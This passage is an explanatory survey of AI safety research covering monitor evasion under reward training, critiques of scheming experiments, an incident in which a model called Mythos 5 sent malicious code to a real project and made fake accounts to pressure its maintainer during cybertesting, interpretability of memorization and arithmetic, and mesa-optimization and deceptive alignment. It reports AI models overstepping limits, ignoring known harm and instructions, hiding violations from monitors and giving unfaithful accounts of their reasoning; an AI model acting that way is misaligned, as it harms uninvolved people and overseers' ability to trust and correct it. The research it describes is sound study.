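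Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, describes how such a difference could arise in safety training. An AI agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that the mission is worth 10 points and that the agent succeeds 40% of the time if it keeps the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. Keeping the rule earns 4 points on average. Breaking it earns 9 points, minus a 20-point penalty whenever the monitor notices:

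- If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule earns 9 − 6 = 3 points, so training favors keeping it.
- If the agent gets better at hiding and the monitor catches only 20%, breaking the rule earns 9 − 4 = 5 points, so training favors breaking it.

One model may follow a rule because of what the rule protects, and another only because it is being monitored. They could behave identically until the second gets better at hiding violations. Baum argues that more training can make a model less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor.

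### Imitated scheming

Language models are a harder case because they learn from human writing, which includes many stories about *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intend. A model that deceives its overseers in an experiment may only be continuing a familiar kind of plot, and it is unclear whether that makes the model less dangerous.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it.

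They find similar weaknesses in the scheming research, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of proper control conditions. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but we would expect the same result from models that simply follow instructions.

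In other experiments, researchers tell a model to complete a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down. If the model sometimes carries on, it can seem to be trying to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If its choices are inconsistent there too, the original experiment may only show how models handle contradictory instructions.

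They also compare a model to a skilled actor who can play a gangster convincingly and even improvise new scenes. We learn little from the performance about what the actor wants or how the actor will behave off stage.

Defenders of the experiments reply that the character is what matters, because users mostly deal with the helpful assistant that developers have trained the model to play. If that assistant lies to reach a goal, it makes sense to speak of the character's goals, whatever is true of the network underneath. Another reply is that some experiments only test whether safety training ever fails, and one clear failure is enough to show that it does, even without a control condition. The comparison with an actor also assumes that actions in a role are pretend, but a model connected to a computer sends real commands whatever role it plays.

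Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model capable of scheming creates some risk even if it has no tendency to scheme. But they think this risk is of a different order, because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do".

A model that imitates a schemer does as much damage as a real one once it attacks, but the two should respond differently to new information, which gives us a way to tell them apart. An imitator should stop when it learns that the harm is real, and an obedient imitator should stop when told to. A schemer would stop only if stopping served its goal.

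### A test with a real target

Something close to this test happened by accident in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government research body where Summerfield and colleagues had written their paper. AISI was measuring how well models could break into computer systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says it ran such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

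Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, it targeted a real software project instead. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

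In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it attacked because it believed this, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a simulation with no internet access. They restarted the task just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that it relied on. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They also asked the model directly about the attack.

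After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But its attack rate didn't fall, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The actor in the analogy should stop on learning that the target is real, but Mythos 5 kept going after it learned this. It usually obeyed an explicit order, as Summerfield and colleagues might expect, though 3 failures in 25 is well short of full compliance. Its behavior also doesn't look much like a hidden plan, since a note in a summary was usually enough to end it.

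Järviniemi and colleagues propose that the model uses a form of *motivated reasoning*, in which its conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants have one too. Every invalid argument favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

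Baum suggests that a model might give good answers about safety and still act badly if it can distinguish safety training from task training. It may then learn to respect the rules only in situations that resemble safety training. This fits the AISI results, but Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence about training indirect, because they didn't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

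They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
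| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models both have perfect scores. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because something was in the way, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the rules or the harm as its reason for not attacking. Its score is also hard to interpret, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. Real assessors therefore face the same problem as in the example of the 1,000 refusals.

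The stated reasons are only a partial guide to the mechanism because they come from the reasoning that models write out before they act, which may not reflect what produces the action. GPT-6 Astra's figure needs particular caution because in 89% of runs its written reasoning included the claim that the results of its commands were fabricated.

### Behavior as evidence about the inside

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside models isn't enough to settle whether their reasoning is motivated. They criticize a common method in which researchers list the features of a belief, a desire or an intention, look for an internal state with those features, and conclude that the model has that mental state.

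Friedman and Duede's main worry is that several mental states may fit the same internal evidence. Philosophers distinguish *belief* from *acceptance*, which means treating something as settled for a practical purpose, as a defense lawyer might treat a client's innocence. Both can guide action, and a probe can pick up both. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance can vary with the stakes. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two on their own.

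The Mythos 5 experiments included changes of this kind. Extra evidence changed the model's answers about the maintainer but not its actions. If a probe had found an internal state representing the maintainer as simulated, these results would suggest the state was closer to acceptance for the sake of the task than to belief.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behavior, and they give an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Biologists had studied their responses by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realized that such signals are mostly used for communication and that signals from prey cover a much smaller area of the body. They then tested these smaller signals and found a filtering mechanism they had missed. The Manhattan taxi model's trouble with detours was likewise noticed before anyone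 looked inside the model for the cause.

For language models, they recommend varying the training, the standing instructions, the type of request, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They also call for *severe* tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. A model that behaves well only during tests would still refuse a thousand obvious test questions, so such questions are not a severe test of good conduct.

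This is a strong case against reading mental states directly off a network's activations, but it doesn't follow that behavior is enough. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that good behavior in one context may not carry over to another. They see the slow, context-by-context progress this requires as appropriate caution. But a company deciding whether to give a model access to a hospital's network would have to judge whether the hospital differs from the tests in a way that matters, and that depends on what made the model behave well in the tests.

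## Memorization, rules of thumb and general algorithms in trained networks

It is hard to establish how a model produces anything as broad as good behavior. For narrower skills, such as adding two numbers or reciting a text, researchers have examined the internals of trained networks and traced how the answers arise. These networks rarely rely on only one mechanism. Most mix several, sometimes when computing a single sum.

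### What counts as memorization

A model has *memorized* an output if it produces that output because training stored the same case or a very similar one. Researchers measure this in three main ways, which can give conflicting results.

*Verbatim recall* is the easiest to test. A researcher gives the model the first 32 tokens of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 32. Some models can recite much longer passages. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from a four-word prompt, according to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models.

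However, a correct continuation doesn't prove that the model recalled it. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier examined passages that passed the 32-token test. One was computer code that draws a series of arrows numbered 2, 3, 4 and 5. It occurred only twice in the training data, but anyone could continue it. Another, from a news report about a pilot, occurred 783 times, and nobody could continue it word for word without having seen it.

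Dentan and colleagues then looked at *attention*, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens it uses to choose the next one. They trained small classifiers to sort passages into guessed, recalled and non-memorized, using only the model's attention patterns. The classifiers scored at least 89% on each group by a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. An older scheme with four groups scored only 65% on its worst group. Guessing relied mostly on the model's lower layers, and recall mostly on links between neighboring tokens in its upper layers. The model therefore produced perfect continuations by two different mechanisms.

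*Counterfactual memorization* measures how much worse a model does on an item if that item is left out of its training. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it as a difference between two averages:

mem(*x*) = (average performance on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*)

Memorization of an item can be scored as the difference in accuracy on it between models trained with it and models trained without it. If models trained on a list containing one student's locker code give the code correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it never do, the score is 0.9. If models answer 17 + 25 correctly 98% of the time whether or not that sum was in their training data, the score is 0. To avoid retraining for every item, researchers can train many models on random parts of the data and compare those trained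 on an item with those that weren't. But training many copies isn't feasible for the largest models, and the score describes a training procedure more than any one finished model.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure of memorization on compression, so that it needs only the finished model. The better a model predicts a passage, the fewer bits it takes to store that passage with the model's help. If the model gives the passage probability *p*, it takes about −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) bits. The paper compares this number with the number of bits needed using a *reference model*, which represents general knowledge of the subject. If a sentence takes 60 bits with the reference model and 15 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 45 bits about that sentence. If it takes the same number of bits with both, the score is zero.

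The comparison with a reference model is meant to avoid counting skill as memory. One example is the value of 2<sup>100</sup>, which has 31 digits. A model that outputs all of them may have memorized or calculated them, and if the reference model can also produce them, they count as generalization. The weakness is that the result depends on the reference model. If it were bad at arithmetic, a model that was good at arithmetic would seem to have memorized its answers.

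### How much a network can store

Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can memorize by training small language models on data with no patterns to generalize from. The data were random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries 11 bits, so each string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no rule could describe it in fewer. If the strings could be encoded in fewer bits with the trained model's help, the model must have memorized the difference.

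As they repeated this with larger and larger sets of strings, the number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is enough for some 36,000 strings. Across models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits of computer memory and 3.83 when it took up 32, so doubling the computer memory raised the average by only 9%.

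The well-known figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from these experiments, which used models with at most 20 million parameters. It is a lower bound, since a better training method might get the models to memorize more. It also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another family of small models, trained to memorize random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

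The capacity estimate implies that a language model can't store a copy of all its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the text.

In experiments on real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to improve on new text. One theory is that a model at capacity has to save space by sharing information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. With enough training text and no duplicates, the models correctly completed training passages hardly more often than unseen ones, so they were guessing the correct completions rather than recalling them.

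Networks may not always memorize first and generalize afterward. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that the two abilities emerge at about the same time, early in training, and depend on each other. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis in which one network stores facts and learns rules at the same time.

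### From stored examples to an algorithm

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest case of a network replacing one mechanism with another. In this toy problem, a small network had to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way, so 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them.

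The network soon got every training sum right but still failed on sums it hadn't seen, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the network had learned. It works by turning numbers into angles, and an ordinary 12-hour clock is enough to show the steps for 9 + 5:

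1. Convert each number to an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°.
2. Add the angles using school trigonometry. The cosine of the sum is cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
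3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and 60°. The right answer has no gap and scores 1.
4. Repeat with a hand that turns at a different speed, and add up the scores.

The last step helps because 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock score 0.87 with the ordinary hand, which is close to the winning score. A hand that moves 150° per hour separates them clearly from the winner.

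| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The real network used five hands. To check this, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of its output and measured the *loss*, the error that training tries to reduce. Deleting any one of the five hands raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions worse.

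They could then track how the network's mechanism changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorized. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it built the trigonometric algorithm alongside its stored answers. From 9,400 to 14,000 it removed the stored answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in this phase. It removed them because of *weight decay*, a common training setting that keeps shrinking the parameters and so favors compact solutions. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

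Test results barely changed during the 8,000 passes in which the algorithm was forming. The network was still perfect on the sums it had trained on and poor on the rest. Nanda and colleagues could see the algorithm forming only by removing the five hands from the network's output and checking how much worse it then did on the training sums. In this case, looking inside the network gave earlier warning of a new ability than testing did. But they couldn't tell from this when the jump would come, and they knew which five hands to look for only because they had already analyzed the finished network.

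*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of algorithm in an image generator that had to produce a picture of the answer.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network can multiply on a clock by a tidy method. It rewrites each number as a power of some base and adds the exponents. With division by 7, for instance, 3<sup>3</sup> leaves a remainder of 6 and 3<sup>4</sup> leaves 4, so 6 × 4 leaves the same remainder as 3<sup>7</sup>, which is 3. Earlier researchers had missed this method because they analyzed the network with a mathematical tool suited to addition, and they had concluded that networks must multiply in a messier way. So when researchers fail to find an algorithm in a network, the reason may be how they looked for it.

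### Arithmetic in language models

Nanda's network was trained only to add, on the same few thousand sums repeated thousands of times, whereas a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in four language models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found neither a memorized list of sums nor a general procedure.

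While the model worked on a problem such as 226 − 68, they replaced the activations of one component with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer shifted. They found a small part of the model that accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems. Within each important layer, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of these important neurons to at least one type of narrow rule. One neuron became active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and made all the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Many weak rules together can produce an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose a second neuron makes results between 140 and 165 more likely, and a third does the same for results ending in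 8. Then 158 is the only number that all three make more likely. The researchers call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied by only 29 points on average, from about 95%, because the other rules partly made up for the loss. The models' own mistakes had a similar cause. The rules supported the right answer slightly less strongly overall on sums that a model got wrong, even though, if anything, more rules applied to those sums than to the ones it got right. In one model whose training history is public, the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign of a sudden replacement like the one in Nanda's network.

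Other researchers describe something closer to a general algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models place numbers along a helix and add them by a version of the clock method. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that some parts of a model estimate the size of the answer while others work out facts such as whether it is even. The rule-of-thumb and algorithm accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the same neuron can fit both. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a narrow rule, but its response is also a wave that repeats every two numbers, which a researcher looking for the clock method would notice.

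The practical difference is how widely a method works. A general procedure for addition, for example, should also work on longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small language model after extra training on arithmetic. A probe could read the last digit of each number from the model's activations, but could barely detect the last digit of their sum. Even after the internal representation improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. The model represented some of the information it needed but lacked a general procedure for using it.

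A commercial model shows how a table and an estimate can combine into something close to a procedure. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses two paths at once:

- One path is rough. It registers that a number near 36 is being added to one near 60 and puts the sum somewhere near 92.
- The other is exact but covers only the last digit. It looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

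The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. Combining the estimate with the last digit always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. The table needs only 100 entries, one for each possible pair of digits, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schoolchildren learn to do. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately. This is another reason to be cautious about the explanations that Mythos 5 and other models gave for holding back from an attack.

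The model also reuses the lookup-table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the model using the entry in a table of astronomical measurements, to predict when an observation would end, and in a citation, to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. For the citation, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

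Models also use memory and inference in parallel to answer factual questions. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model also had a shortcut that linked Dallas directly to Austin. They found such parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied.

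### Taking out the narrow parts

If memory and general computation coexist in a model, it may be possible to remove one and see which abilities remain. Goodfire tried this without first choosing which texts the model should forget. It used *curvature*, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly in a given direction.

Changing parameters that a model uses for nearly all text raises its average loss steeply, while changing those it uses only for a few memorized passages ruins the passages but barely affects the average. Directions in which the average loss has low curvature should therefore contain memorized material and other rarely used patterns. The relation is reversed for the loss on a single memorized passage, because exact wording is easy to break. Goodfire estimated the curvature by running each model on a sample of its training text, then split the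 model's parameters into directions and set the flattest ones to zero.

After the edit, the models' ability to recite memorized text fell to between 3% and 16% of its original level. Logical reasoning held up or improved slightly. In one example from *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), an edited model did better at evaluating a chain of "and", "or" and "not". Arithmetic and the recall of facts suffered, but less than recitation did. On school word problems, an edited model could set out the right steps and then get the final calculation wrong.

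The edit separates narrow mechanisms from widely used ones, and a narrow mechanism can be either a rule or a memory. For example, a neuron that responds only to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 is inactive for nearly every text, so the edit would probably remove it too. The damage to arithmetic therefore doesn't show that the models had stored their sums one by one. Goodfire also warns that the edit can remove too much and still miss some memorized passages.

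In an experiment with image classifiers, Goodfire gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. Before Goodfire edited the model, it gave the random label for 82% of those images and the correct one for 11%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the correct one for 67%. Evidently the model could already recognize most of the images before the edit, but the memorized labels overrode the correct ones.

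### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, used invented facts to test the common view that memorization is the opposite of understanding, and that a model drilled on fixed strings can't do anything else with them. They first trained models on strings of two names, such as "Gene Finley" and "Cody Ross", with a meaningless symbol between them. Nothing in the strings indicated how the two people were connected.

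They then briefly trained the models on some of the same pairs phrased as questions, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. Afterward the models could also name the mothers of people whose pairs had appeared only with the symbol, even when the question was worded differently or asked in German or Chinese. The models did not give these names in response to unrelated questions, so they had linked the symbol to motherhood in particular.

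More drilling made this work better. The table shows results for 100 invented facts about books and their authors. The second stage used 50 of these facts, in one phrasing, for a single pass.

| Passes through the strings in the rote stage | Accuracy with the meaningless symbol | Accuracy with new phrasings after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
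| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Even a single fact in a single phrasing, repeated eight times, raised accuracy on new phrasings to about 75%.

The models did not work out any facts they had not stored. They still could not have named the mother of someone who never appeared in the strings. Only their access to the list generalized, because they already knew what a mother is and how to ask about one in several languages. Still, the result counts against treating memorized material as inert. A tester who asked ordinary questions after the rote stage would have concluded that the models knew rather little, since their accuracy averaged 36% across five kinds of fact. A few minutes of further training would have made that assessment badly wrong. Wu and colleagues add that someone could attach a harmful meaning to memorized facts in the same way.

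### Lookup tables by design

The tables described so far emerged in training, but engineers have also begun to build them in. *L3* (Tseng and De Sa, 2026) adds layers to a language model that consist mainly of a large table. Each token has its own stored entries, from one for a rare fragment such as "orm" to 512 for a common word such as "then". When a token comes up, the model fetches its entries and weights them according to the context. Models with these layers outperformed ordinary models that used the same amount of computation, at sizes up to 2.6 billion active parameters.

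*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces a similar design called Engram, which *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) attributes to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Engram looks up short sequences of tokens instead of single ones. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into an address, and the model adjusts the content stored there to suit the context. This is meant to save the computation a model would otherwise use to recognize stock phrases. *NGM* (2026) lists several more designs of this kind, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

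Part of such a model is literally a lookup table. Its entries are lists of numbers that the rest of the network processes, whereas the entries in Block's table are finished replies. It therefore makes more sense to ask which parts of a given task the model looks up, which it computes, and on which inputs the combination fails than to ask whether the whole model is a lookup table.

### How far the evidence reaches

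Researchers can answer that question for only a small share of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those, they captured only a fraction of the mechanism. They also trace a more readable substitute that imperfectly imitates the original model, rather than the model itself, and they take the attention patterns as given.

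They therefore treat each trace as a hypothesis and test it by changing the original model's activations. Such tests are essential because a part's role may not be visible otherwise. In the *Polymer* citation, the table entry for 6 and 9 had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but suppressing it also changed the later steps, which showed its importance. However, a small effect doesn't prove that a part is unimportant, because other mechanisms can make up for whatever the researcher removes, as they did in Nikankin's experiments. Several explanations can also pass the same test. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that rules of thumb explain how models compare quantities, but it acknowledges that its methods can't rule out exact computation and that one model may use both.

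Findings about one network may also not apply to others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks of different types, or with different training settings, learned different mechanisms for the same clock sums, but it argues that these mechanisms share an algorithm at a more abstract level. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, and note that a model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently. They also looked at types of rule that people can recognize, and a network may use others.

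These gaps matter most when researchers look for something dangerous and don't find it. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 10% chance of containing a mechanism for deceiving its overseers, and that the available tools would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think their own method could justify only a very modest change of opinion about whether a model is dangerous.

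## Search inside a model, and whether dangerous goal pursuit needs it

AI safety researchers have worried most about search. While it runs, a system that *searches* generates candidates, such as moves or plans, evaluates them against a criterion, such as winning, and chooses the one that scores best. The town's map-based system did this with routes.

*Look-ahead* is the narrower ability to work out what would follow from a course of action. A system can do this for one course of action without comparing it with any other, so look-ahead alone isn't search.

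### The price of search

Chess shows why search takes so much computation. With about 35 legal moves in each position, there are 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or about 1.5 million, possible sequences for the next four moves (two by each side). For the next eight moves, there are more than 2 trillion.

Strong chess programs therefore explore only the lines that look promising. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, uses a neural network to find them. The network has a *policy* output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a *value* output, which estimates who will win. A separate search procedure, written by programmers, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. It spends most of its effort on moves the network rates highly and plays the move it has explored most.

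Leela's search is easy to see because people wrote it. It is harder to tell whether a network can learn to search internally when nobody has built in a search procedure.

### Paying for search in advance

A system can avoid most of the computation that search requires by storing the results of earlier searches. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes *direct* optimization, which works out each new problem from scratch, from *amortized* optimization, which learns from many solved problems and then answers new ones quickly. Solving the original problems still takes computation, but that work is spread over every later use. The town's lookup table is an extreme case, since whoever wrote it worked out each route once.

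Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far this can go in chess. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, a simple program runs the network on each legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

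This player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. It did worse against other programs. The table shows ratings from a tournament among them, including AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that Leela builds on.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
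|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Next move only | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy output only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | Many moves deep | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Many moves deep | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per move | Many moves deep | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela with search would score about 96% against its policy output alone, according to the usual rating formula. A model relying only on stored skill can therefore beat nearly all humans and still lose badly to the same model with search.

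Ruoss and colleagues describe their player as using no explicit search, but the program around the network compares about 30 candidate moves and picks the best. It therefore has all three parts of a search, though it looks only one move ahead. The network's ratings approximate the results of Stockfish's much deeper search.

The player also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When far ahead, it rated several moves as almost certain wins. Because it had no memory of its earlier moves, it could start on one winning plan, switch to another, and end up drawing or even losing. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

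Millidge thinks the two kinds of optimizer also differ in safety. A direct optimizer with enough computing time can arrive at behavior unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well it generalizes from its data, so its behavior should mostly stay close to what it has learned, and developers can influence that behavior by choosing the data. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two but rely mostly on amortized skill. People seem to do the same, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

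### Why search seemed dangerous

The classic argument for worrying about search comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle was an optimizer, but the cap itself isn't.

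Training is an optimizer too, because it looks for parameters that score well on the developers' objective. If it produces a network that also searches, there are two objectives, one that training uses to score the network and one that the network uses to score its options. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below". Nobody writes the mesa-optimizer's objective, and training only favors objectives that lead to good scores on the training data.

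In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its training score is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things will plan an efficient route to the wrong place. Its skill carries over to the new maze because it makes a new plan there. A more capable agent might understand what its trainers want and behave well only until training ends, which they call *deceptive alignment*.

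They also explain why training might produce a searcher that nobody asked for. Suppose training can spend a total effort *P* on a network that must handle *N* situations, each of which needs a different response. The network can do an amount of search *x* for itself in each situation, and building that ability costs training an effort of *f*(*x*). Training divides whatever effort is left among the situations, so the total effort that goes into each one is:

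(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

For illustration, let *P* be 1,000, and let a search ability of 10 cost 500 to build:

- With 10 situations, a network without search gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 units of effort per situation. A searcher gets 500 / 10 + 10 = 60, so search is a bad investment.
- With 1,000 situations, a network without search gets 1 unit per situation. A searcher gets 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, so search pays off.

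With these numbers, the break-even point is 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It leaves out, for instance, that one rule of thumb may serve many situations. They also say that pressure to keep a network compact favors search, since a method for solving mazes takes less space than the solutions to many mazes, while pressure to answer quickly discourages it. A network that stored a separate answer for each input could never be a mesa-optimizer.

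The argument assumes that search makes a system pursue a coherent objective. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Hubinger later said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* as another approach. On Dennett's view, we can treat something as having goals if doing so helps us predict it. A collection of rules of thumb that reliably steered toward an outcome could then have a goal without searching.

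### Look-ahead in a chess network

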